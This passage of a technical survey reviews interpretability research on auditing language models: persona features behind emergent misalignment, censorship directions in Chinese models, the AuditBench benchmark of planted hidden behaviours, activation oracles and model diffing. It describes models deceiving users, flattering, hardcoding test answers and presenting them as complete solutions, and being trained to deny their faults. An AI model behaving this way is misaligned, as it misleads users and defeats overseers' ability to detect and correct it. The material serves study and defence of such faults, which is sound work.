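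The features with the largest effects were mostly in layers 7 to 11 of Llama and 11 to 15 of Qwen. Arditi and Chen chose layer 11 for Llama and layer 15 for Qwen, read the labels and example texts, and picked ten features from each model. One Llama feature is active on prompts for a chatbot to play an evil character without rules. When they steered Llama with this feature and offered it one wish, it responded with a request that the user hack a government facility and cause a nuclear meltdown. Other Llama features concern scams and psychological manipulation, and some of the Qwen features concern sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains.

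Ablating the ten features at that one layer significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers in both models, and the answers stayed coherent. Some misalignment remained, which isn't surprising because the cosine similarities between δ and the ten Llama features were only 0.08 to 0.13. If the ten directions don't overlap, they account for only about 11% of the squared length of δ. The write-up doesn't compare the result with ablating ten random features, which would show how much of the drop is due to these features.

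Arditi and Chen were surprised that many of the same features also rose, though by less, when they fine-tuned the model on good medical advice. They tentatively guess that chat training suppresses these features and any further fine-tuning partly undoes that suppression. In a comment on the post, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment suggested that narrow fine-tuning makes a model worse in general, including at behaving as an assistant should. Whatever the reason, an outsider who saw an "evil persona" feature rise after harmless fine-tuning could easily raise a false alarm.

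The commenter also asked whether the features would be the same in another fine-tuning run. Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, and 145 of the top 200 features in Llama and 158 in Qwen appeared in all three runs. These included all ten of the chosen features in Llama but only five of the ten in Qwen. This shows that the fine-tuning changes the model in a repeatable way, but all the runs used the same SAE, and a second SAE might divide the change into different features.

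### What OpenAI found in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied the same fault in OpenAI's own model, GPT-4o. Their SAE was much larger, with 2.1 million features, and was trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They averaged each feature's strength over 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and took the 1,000 features that rose most. They then steered the model with each one and found ten that stood out.

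The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to take on a character. Several others concerned sarcasm. Both studies therefore found features for sarcasm and for the characters used in attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The studies used different models, text and ways of ranking features, so their agreement is unlikely to come from a quirk of one SAE. It also suggests that an outsider's much smaller SAE is good enough to find the main features behind this fault.

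OpenAI's evidence goes further in two ways. First, steering worked in both directions. Adding the toxic persona feature made the healthy GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the faulty versions. Wang and colleagues limited the steering so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. Second, how much the feature's activation rose perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their collection. When they mixed good and bad training examples, the activation rose substantially at 5% bad data, while the usual test questions showed misalignment only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

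A later post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), looked at the features whose activity fell most. One is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and its activity resembles the model's usual helpful tone. Steering with this feature brought misaligned and incoherent answers each below 1% in every faulty model.

This result makes it harder to infer a cause from a successful repair. Many of the features that restored good behaviour caused little misbehaviour when OpenAI suppressed them in the healthy GPT-4o. OpenAI describes these features as protective and the toxic persona features as drivers of the fault. An outsider who tests only whether steering repairs a model could confuse the two.

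### Comparing the faulty model with a healthy twin

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on bad advice and another on good advice about the same subject. To remove changes that good advice also causes, they subtracted the good-advice copy's feature strengths, rather than the original model's, from those of the bad-advice copy. For example, if a feature's average strength is 0.2 in the original model, 0.5 after good advice and 0.8 after bad advice, it rises by 0.6 from the original, but only 0.3 of that is specific to the bad advice.

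They used published SAEs for four open-weight models. Models fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for their healthy twins. They then read the labels of the 200 features that rose most, selected about 30 per model, and steered the healthy twins with them. The table shows the results when at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

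| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Rate after training on bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 20.7% |

Three of the four Llama features in the table, and one of the Qwen features, were also on Arditi and Chen's lists. Both studies used the same SAEs for these models, but they selected features differently.

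Vetter and colleagues also ran the control missing from the earlier work, steering three of the models with 50 random features from the same top 200. On average, the best coherent result was 0.06% to 0.20% misaligned answers, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features selected by label. How much a feature had risen didn't predict its effect at all. An investigator who chose features by rank alone would therefore probably pick many unrelated to the fault.

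Steering could also repair the faulty models. Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, reduced misalignment to about 1%. Strengthening a Llama feature that had weakened, associated with statements about the assistant's role, reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% in the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. But steering with the features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 didn't reliably remove it. Those features can make a model misbehave, but apparently through a different mechanism from the one in the fine-tuned model.

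### The text behind the features

The persona features exist before the bad fine-tuning, so the models probably learned them from pretraining text. That text isn't public, so Vetter and colleagues instead ran a million web documents from an open collection through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated 23 features that cause misalignment. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

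They then tested whether such documents could cause the fault. Fine-tuning on human-written documents, cleaned up and paired with matching questions, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate of misaligned answers in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents produced a rate of 4.0%.

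So the subject of the documents matters but isn't enough. The question-and-answer format, or something about text written by a model, seems to matter too. The documents that activate a feature can show an outsider what concept the model learned, but not which training made the model act on it.

### Transplanting and removing a direction

An investigator can also look for the fault without an SAE. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, averaged Qwen2.5-32B's activations on misaligned answers and on aligned ones, then took the difference between the two averages. The result is a single direction, found in the same way as the refusal direction.

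To test whether the direction can cause misbehaviour, they took it from one fine-tuned model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. Misaligned answers rose to 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction of the same length. The effect is small but fairly consistent across three training seeds. A fourth seed could not be tested because it produced too few misaligned answers to compute a direction.

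The opposite test used a model that gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction in a band of late layers reduced this to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left it near 22%. About half of the misbehaviour therefore depended on that direction at those layers. Ablating it at every layer reduced the rate to 3.1% but also made the answers less coherent.

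A second persona direction shows why both tests are necessary. Drake and Eberstadt built it from the healthy model, using no data on emergent misalignment. Adding it made 11.5% of the healthy model's answers misaligned, so steering alone would have made the direction look like a success. But when they ablated it in the faulty model, 27.3% of answers were still misaligned.

There may not be a single misaligned persona. Drake and Eberstadt computed directions for models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After correcting for the general tendency of activations to point in similar directions, the similarity was 0.27 between the code and medical directions and at most 0.12 for every other pair. Ablating the direction for insecure code did not repair the model trained on bad medical advice.

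The result also depends on how the model was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced 3.4% misaligned answers with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, and 0.3% when all the weights were trained. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced more than 20% with both methods. Most of these experiments used one family of models, so the pattern may not hold in other models.

Knowing the direction doesn't guarantee a way to prevent the fault either. When Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from that direction during training on bad medical advice, the finished model's misalignment rate rose from about 19% to 28%. In the 7B model it rose from about 24% to 50%. Random directions had no such effect. Perhaps the model learned to compensate for the steering and kept doing so after the steering stopped.

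In emergent misalignment, adding the features clearly causes the fault. The evidence that ordinary misbehaviour depends on them is good but partial, since ablating them usually leaves some of it. The conditions are also favourable for an investigator. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that simple tools can reveal what a model was narrowly fine-tuned on. Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward because they knew the fault, could grade it easily, and had the model from just before a brief period of fine-tuning.

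### A fault no researcher planted

Political censorship is a harder and more realistic case because nobody created it for an experiment, though outsiders at least know which topics to ask about. According to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax models often refuse to answer, give false information or leave out key facts when asked about sensitive topics in Chinese politics and history.

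One way to look for the cause is to compare a Chinese model with an American one. Their activations can't simply be subtracted, because the two models have different layers and represent concepts along different directions. A crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on two models at once, gets around this by learning one list of feature strengths, z, for both. Leaving out the offsets:

z = σ(½(W_A h_A + W_B h_B))

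ĥ_A = D_A z

ĥ_B = D_B z

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on the same text. Each feature has one direction in D_A and another in D_B. If these directions have lengths 3 and 1, the feature's relative size in A is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. A feature that belongs only to A would have a relative size of 1.

Ordinary crosscoders are poor at finding features specific to one model, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations usually reduces the total error more. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore reserves 5% of the crosscoder's 131,072 features for each model and prevents them from contributing to the other model's reconstruction.

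The two models also split text into tokens differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while the other uses "198" and "9". The researchers matched the shortest stretches of text that began and ended at token boundaries in both models, and used each model's activation at the last token. They trained on 100 million matched pairs, half from web text and half from chat logs. Collecting the activations and training one crosscoder took about 96 GPU-hours, or roughly $250 at the price assumed earlier. Labelling took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for each pair of models, which probably cost far more.

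### Chinese and American slant

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that one of Qwen's reserved features concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. It gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed the feature, and something close to propaganda when they amplified it. Across 30 prompts, changing the feature's strength moved Qwen's slant in both directions while its answers stayed coherent. Steering Llama with the same feature had almost no effect.

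Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it turned a balanced answer into a strong assertion of American superiority, but Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports that suppressing it had no notable effect. These results show that Llama can produce this slant, but not that it normally does. There is much better evidence that the Qwen feature explains something its model does in ordinary use.

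The five crosscoders trained for this comparison used different seeds and numbers of reserved features. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five, and the American one appeared in four. Narrower features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. A second comparison, between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found another party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek built this model on Qwen3-8B's base version, so the finding is weaker confirmation than one from an unrelated model would be.

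The same comparison found a feature the researchers hadn't known to look for, which makes gpt-oss refuse requests for copyrighted text. Amplifying it made the model refuse on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the lyrics it was asked for.

Most of the reserved features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers filtered the features by label, and earlier work on censorship had led them to expect the political ones. The method also can't show whether a developer deliberately trained a slant into a model or the model picked it up from its data. Neither model is a neutral standard for judging the other. If both flattered their users in the same way, the crosscoder would probably put flattery among the shared features, where someone looking for differences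 would miss it.

### Refusals in DeepSeek-R1

On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models trained on its output often end their reasoning immediately, which researchers call thought suppression. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, measured how often this happens in three of the smaller models. The 7B model skipped its reasoning on 75% of sensitive prompts, compared with 5% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. It refused 32% of the sensitive prompts, nearly always after skipping its reasoning. When it answered without reasoning, it often followed the government's position.

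The start of thought suppression is easy to measure in these models. If a double line break follows the marker that opens the reasoning, the reasoning ends at once, whereas after a single line break it begins normally. Cyberey and Evans weighted the activations by the difference between the probabilities of these two line breaks to find a direction for thought suppression. Steering against that direction restored the reasoning, and the 7B model then listed reasons why Tiananmen Square is a taboo subject.

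An example about Taiwan is harder to interpret. Without steering, the model's answer followed the One-China principle. With moderate steering, the answer discussed the issue's complexity, and with strong steering, it described Taiwan as an independent nation. The answer changed with the strength of the steering, so treating the last one as the model's hidden opinion would be a mistake.

Skipping the reasoning, or thought suppression, also doesn't cause the refusals on its own. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 responses from DeepSeek-R1-70B, half of them refusals. Thought suppression occurred in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses with thought suppression were refusals, so it appeared in about 144 refusals and 96 other answers. When Rager and colleagues forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless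 questions, it refused only three. Thought suppression is still a good warning sign of censorship, and on sensitive questions it could contribute to refusals together with something else.

### Removing the political direction

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, used probes to look for a representation of political sensitivity in nine open-weight models. With 24 sensitive prompts and 24 controls, the probes were 100% accurate at every layer tested. This accuracy is little evidence of such a representation, because probes trained on randomly shuffled labels also reached 100% in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. With thousands of dimensions and only 48 examples, a probe can separate almost any two groups.

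A better check is to train on five sensitive topics and test on a sixth. At the best layer, accuracy was 94% to 100% in the eight models with reported results, while shuffled labels gave about 50%. The models seem to represent political sensitivity in a general way.

Frank then computed the average difference between sensitive and control prompts, v, and tried to remove it from four models:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

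Three of them gave accurate answers afterwards. The fourth invented events in 72% of its responses, so removing the direction seems to have damaged its knowledge of history as well as its censorship. Removing random directions, or directions for sentiment or formality, didn't have the same effect on refusals.

The word "remove" is a little misleading here. If v has length 1, setting α to 1 removes the component exactly. In Qwen3-8B, most refusals remained even when α was 2, and they disappeared only at 8. If h·v starts at 3, an α of 8 changes it to 3 − 24 = −21, which is a strong push in the opposite direction. The experiment shows that this direction can switch refusals off, but not that refusals normally depend on it, which is what an ablation should test.

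A follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), subtracted more and more of such a direction, and refusals of Tiananmen prompts fell steadily from 100% to zero. But there were only eight of these prompts, and the model refused just 9 of the 120 political prompts overall.

Refusals are also a poor measure of censorship. Frank found that over three generations of one model family, refusals fell from 25% to zero while answers became more slanted towards the Chinese government's position. Someone who only counted refusals could therefore think an intervention had removed censorship when it had replaced refusals with propaganda. Automated judges don't fully solve this, since they reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did.

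### What to use when there is no healthy version

All the emergent misalignment studies relied on a model that was not misaligned, either to find the features or to show that adding them caused misalignment. For a censored model, the nearest equivalent is often its base version. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the Qwen2.5 base model to reproduce the chat model's activations on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but was much worse on sensitive Chinese topics. This method shows where the models differ but not what causes the difference, and it would miss any slant the base model already had.

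The methods of Frank and of Cyberey and Evans compare one model's activations on different prompts, so an outsider could use them on a model with no published earlier version. But somebody has to know which prompts to compare, and the directions have to be found again for each model. Frank's political directions didn't work when transferred between models from different makers.

A crosscoder may be able to translate directions from one model to another. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for flattery from Llama, found the crosscoder's shared features closest to it, and combined the corresponding directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the result made it flatter users in much the same way. An outsider who had already explained a fault in one model might use this method to look for the same fault in another.

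## Do these tools uncover misbehavior nobody has pointed out?

The researchers who studied emergent misalignment and censorship knew what they were looking for, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model may not know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested which tools help in that situation by planting hidden behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and giving each version to an AI agent with no hint of what to look for. One of the tools was Goodfire's SAE for Llama. Goodfire is separate from both Meta, which trained the model, and the group that built the benchmark.

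### Planting a behaviour and hiding it

The benchmark has 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the situation. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. Another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. A third hardcodes the expected answers when a programming problem is impossible, then presents the result as a complete solution.

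Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained the transcript models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the document models on 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, whose evaluators had noticed the behaviour. All the models play the part of PRISM-4.

Document models confessed on about 51% of test prompts when asked, and transcript models on 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' March 2026 announcement. The researchers therefore trained the models to stop confessing, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used transcripts in which another model had rewritten the confessions to remove anything revealing. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used the original confessions, as examples of what not to write, and suppressed confessions more effectively. Combining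 fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

### The investigator and its tools

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It could always chat with the suspect model and set that model's system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if a judge model found the planted behaviour among them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on every suspect model with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 11,648 runs.

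In one configuration the investigator had only chat. The other twelve each added one tool:

- Four were black-box tools. Prefilling makes the model begin its answer with chosen words, user sampling has it write the user's side of a conversation, and text completion has it continue raw text with no chat format. The fourth, Petri, supplies the results of a separate automated audit.
- Three were scaffolded versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the suspect model on all of them and returns the results together.
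- Five were white-box tools: Goodfire's SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations), and two kinds of steering. One kind pushes the model towards honesty, and the other towards the state it is in when a prefill invites a confession.

Many commercial chat services don't allow user sampling or raw text completion. Anyone who runs the weights can use both, so having the weights is an advantage even for black-box methods.

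### What worked

With chat alone, the investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Only the scaffolded tools raised this by a large margin.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
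| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Most of the gains came from the document models. In these models, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after SFT and 82.6% after KTO, probably because continuing raw text resembles the training that planted the behaviour. In transcript models with KTO, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

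The SAE and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. On document models with SFT, the easiest type, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On transcript models with SFT, the average was about 34% with or without white-box tools. After KTO, white-box tools scored 3.5 points below chat alone on document models and 3.8 points below it on transcript models.

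Honesty steering probably accounts for most of that loss. It was 11 points worse than chat alone on the easiest models and, calculating from the overall figures, about 14 points worse on average across the other three types. If the gap was similar on each of those three, the other four white-box tools averaged only about one point below chat alone after KTO, which could easily be chance. Without honesty steering, the white-box average on the easiest models rises to about 51%.

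AuditBench's score doesn't count false alarms. An investigator that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one succeeds, and every model in the benchmark has something to find. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a tool would lead investigators to suspect harmless models, as happened in the sandbagging game.

### Two cases with the SAE

The SAE helped most clearly with a document model that is sceptical of AI regulation only when it discusses specific legislation. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. The features active on generic prompts included ones for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. It then found that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular.

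The SAE found something useful, but other tools did better on the same model. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, which only collects the model's continuations of ordinary text.

In the second case, the investigator saw the right feature but didn't understand its importance. On the model that hardcodes test answers, one active feature had a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A person who knew about the cheating would see the connection at once. The investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never gave the model an impossible problem.

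No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling, which has the model write the user's messages, helped in 15 of 16 runs on the document model and 14 of 16 on the transcript model, both with SFT. The model wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different AI companies.

### Why good evidence doesn't always help

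Sheshadri and colleagues checked separately whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. They found that tools with informative output didn't necessarily help the investigator, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap, and they give three reasons for it.

The investigator often didn't use the tools enough. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the start of the model's response, it often chose an opening the model would have written anyway. Scaffolding helped because the helper model produced many varied inputs whether or not the investigator would have thought of them.

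Some tools also distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used the questions to test ideas from the summaries. Petri helped with one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which the investigator found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But the investigator found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs instead of 60.

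Finally, recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than working out an unknown behaviour from the evidence. This difficulty also affected black-box tools. Petri's summaries of one model described it growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

An SAE also gives the investigator a long list of features to search. The benchmark's SAE tool took the 50 strongest features at every token of 50 prompts, which would give 100,000 labels if each prompt had 40 tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to shorten the list. It first removed features about syntax and other low-level patterns, then scored how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme. The tool kept only tokens that scored at least 0.4.

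They chose this threshold by testing eleven values on 12 of the benchmark's models, whose hidden behaviours they knew. Lower thresholds left too much noise, and higher ones removed too much. The logit lens and the steering tools needed similar tuning. An outsider could reuse these settings on another model, but would have no known faults to check them against. The filter might also discard a single important feature, such as one for deception, because the other features at that token were unrelated to it.

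### Did the benchmark give the white-box tools a fair chance?

The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools each returned a fixed report on the same 50 generic prompts. The investigator couldn't run the SAE on a programming problem or ask the oracle a question of its own choosing, so a behaviour that depends on the situation might not show up. The scaffolded black-box tools did accept a hint about what to explore. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned the white-box tools only on models trained with SFT, which may partly explain why the tools did worse on models trained with KTO.

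How well honesty steering works depends heavily on how it is implemented. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced the examples used to find the honesty direction and changed how the steering was applied. On the document models, the new version succeeded 83–91% of the time, compared with 35–39% for the original tool and 42–44% without steering. These changes made one of the least helpful methods in the benchmark about as good as the best black-box tool. The published test covers only document models, so it doesn't show whether the new version would work on the harder transcript models.

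A more capable investigator might also have understood the programming feature. Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to help less as agents improve. It is harder to predict whether the SAE would then compare better with the other tools, because a better investigator would also ask better questions in ordinary chat. Finding out would require running the same 13 configurations with a stronger model as the investigator.

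The main results all come from one base model. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions based on Qwen3-14B, but some of these may be poor tests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of them before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed. If a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, an investigator's failure to find it is weak evidence about the tools.

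### What an activation oracle can read

The activation oracle was one of the two best white-box tools, along with steering based on prefills. Each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours in document models with SFT. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe how to train one. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains the number of a layer, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a text is positive. Near the start of the oracle's own run, an activation v from the other model is added to the activation h at a placeholder:

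h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The formula scales v to the length of h. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 10), h has length 5, so v becomes (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9).

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after an activation. Training it for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on H200s, or about $230 at $2.60 an hour, so an outsider can afford to train one. The oracle works on fine-tuned versions of the model without further training.

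Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On Llama models that followed hidden encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

Getting precise answers from an oracle is harder. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* tested the public oracles for Qwen3 and rated about half of 77 answers as vague or generic. For example, an oracle might correctly mention arrangements of letters but give the wrong word. An investigator can't do much with answers like these, especially when made-up details sound as confident as correct ones.

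An oracle can also appear to read a model's reasoning when it is only recovering nearby words, which much of its training teaches it to do. To check for this, the researchers compared identical phrases from a model's work on complete problems and on problems with missing information. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing. It did better in another test, detecting slight steering towards a pirate persona before the change was visible in the model's text.

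Recovering nearby words probably explains less of the oracle's success in AuditBench, because the prompts there were generic and didn't contain the suspect model's opinion of AI regulation. But vague answers could easily have misled the investigator there too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* modestly reduced vagueness and invention by changing the training data.

### Narrow training leaves readable traces

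A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Minder and colleagues compared narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on the first few tokens of unrelated text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes their method as averaging the differences in activations at those tokens. Translating that average into words, or steering with it, can reveal what the training was about. For instance, a model trained on documents about baking cakes may lean slightly towards "cake" even in text about something else.

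This may explain why AuditBench's document models are easier to audit. They were trained on 40,000 documents about one behaviour, while half of the transcript models' training conversations were ordinary. The SAE that found features for AI regulation may have picked up the subject of the documents. That would help an investigator in the benchmark, but it might not help with a fault that emerged gradually during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit for this reason.

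Mixing ordinary text into the training weakens the trace, but it doesn't always remove it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for it in the scores the two models give to each possible next token:

difference = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the original

They list the tokens whose scores rose most at each position in a collection of ordinary text, then count how often each token appears in these lists. "Cake" might appear in thousands of lists even if it never becomes likely enough for the model to write. Their method found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. It also helped a GPT-5 agent more. On models with many planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of them.

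The better a model organism imitates a normal model, the harder it may be to interpret, though the evidence is mixed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) trained models with biases in medical decisions and gave them to an auditing agent based on Gemma 4 31B. The Jacobian lens revealed less about gender-biased models that kept more of the original's chat quality, but more about race-biased models that were more accurate at the medical task. All three white-box tools helped the agent find racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding age bias.

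AuditBench may be too hard in one respect. It trained every model to deny its fault, and a model that developed a fault by accident may never have had such training. Direct questions could work better on that model than on the ones in the benchmark.

### Comparing a suspect model with its original

The white-box tools in AuditBench examined only the suspect model. An outsider who also has its original can subtract one set of weights from the other. In *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, the researchers did this for all 56 models. They used singular value decomposition, which writes the change in a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

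ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads from one direction, v, and writes along another, u, with strength σ. They kept only the first part of each matrix and added it back to the original model. They thought the strongest part might contain the planted behaviour, while weaker parts contained the training against confession. For example, if σ₁ is 5 and σ₂ is 1, discarding the second part removes only about 4% of the squared size of the change, but might remove most of the denial.

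The researchers then asked each altered model 15 general questions about its habits, and GPT-5 made ten guesses about the model's behaviour from the answers. It succeeded on 85–98% of document models but only 18–38% of transcript models. The transcript models' training included no descriptions of their behaviour, so their answers might have revealed little even with the denial removed. The researchers haven't verified that the two kinds of training differ as clearly as they suggest.

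The result doesn't show how much a stronger investigator helps by itself, because the tool also changed when GPT-5 replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. AuditBench also suits this method well, because each of its models has one planted behaviour, added through LoRA. If a fault came from full training, the largest part of the weight change might hold much less of it. Keeping one part revealed none of the 52 biases in the auditing game's model. Keeping two or three parts revealed three biases, and the investigator began to suspect reward models only with three parts.

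An investigator doesn't always need the original model, which helps when no earlier version has been published. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces adversarial decoding, which amplifies the differences between the next-token scores of the suspect model and those of a reference. Suppose a revealing word has a probability of 0.1% in the suspect model and 0.001% in the reference. Ordinary sampling would rarely produce the word, but amplification can make it appear because it is a hundred times more likely in the suspect model. The method matched the results of the weight comparison, and it also worked when the reference was a model with a safety prompt instead of the original model.

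Comparing two models doesn't require interpretability. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model that described differences in behaviour did about as well as an SAE-based method, and usually described them at a more general level. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that agents comparing two models beat agents examining one when the change was subtle. But on a model trained to have a secret behaviour, the agents comparing models found other differences and missed the secret. Barez and colleagues caution that methods that compare features can mistake an old feature for a new one, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept.

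### Training a model to report its own habits

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours, then trained a single adapter (a small addition to the weights) that makes each version describe its own behaviour. When attached to AuditBench models it wasn't trained on, the adapter raised the investigator's success rate to 59%. The next-best tool had scored 53% and the best white-box tool 44%, but those figures come from the benchmark's first version, before its creators retrained some of the models.

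The adapter takes little compute to run once trained, but training it requires all those faulty models. Its output also includes behaviours the model doesn't have, especially on the original Llama, where it often describes habits from the adapter's training examples. In the auditing game, its output included 16 of the 52 biases but never the goal that connected them.

The adapter also did worse when a fault was already present in the model used to train it, as it would be for an outsider examining a newly released model. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. The adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of answers when they were added after its training, but in only 8% and 10% when they were present from the start. Without the adapter, the models never reported them. An investigator would have to tell these few correct reports from the invented ones.

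### A fault nobody planted

AuditBench's first version also had an unintended fault. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of the investigator's work for such problems. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the suspect model finished its answer and then invented the user's reply. Nearly all of these came from models trained with KTO.

The cause was a mistake in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the KTO examples had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. On prompts chosen to test for the problem, the share of the worst model's answers with an invented reply fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

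They then compared three retrained models with the original Llama, using black-box and white-box methods. They found other unplanned faults, including invented facts about PRISM-4's size, digressions and occasional inappropriate content. An outsider with the same weights could have noticed all of these, and could have found the invented replies by reading transcripts. The outsider would have needed the training data to trace those replies to the misplaced user messages.

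## Can a model be trained to put its own activations into words?

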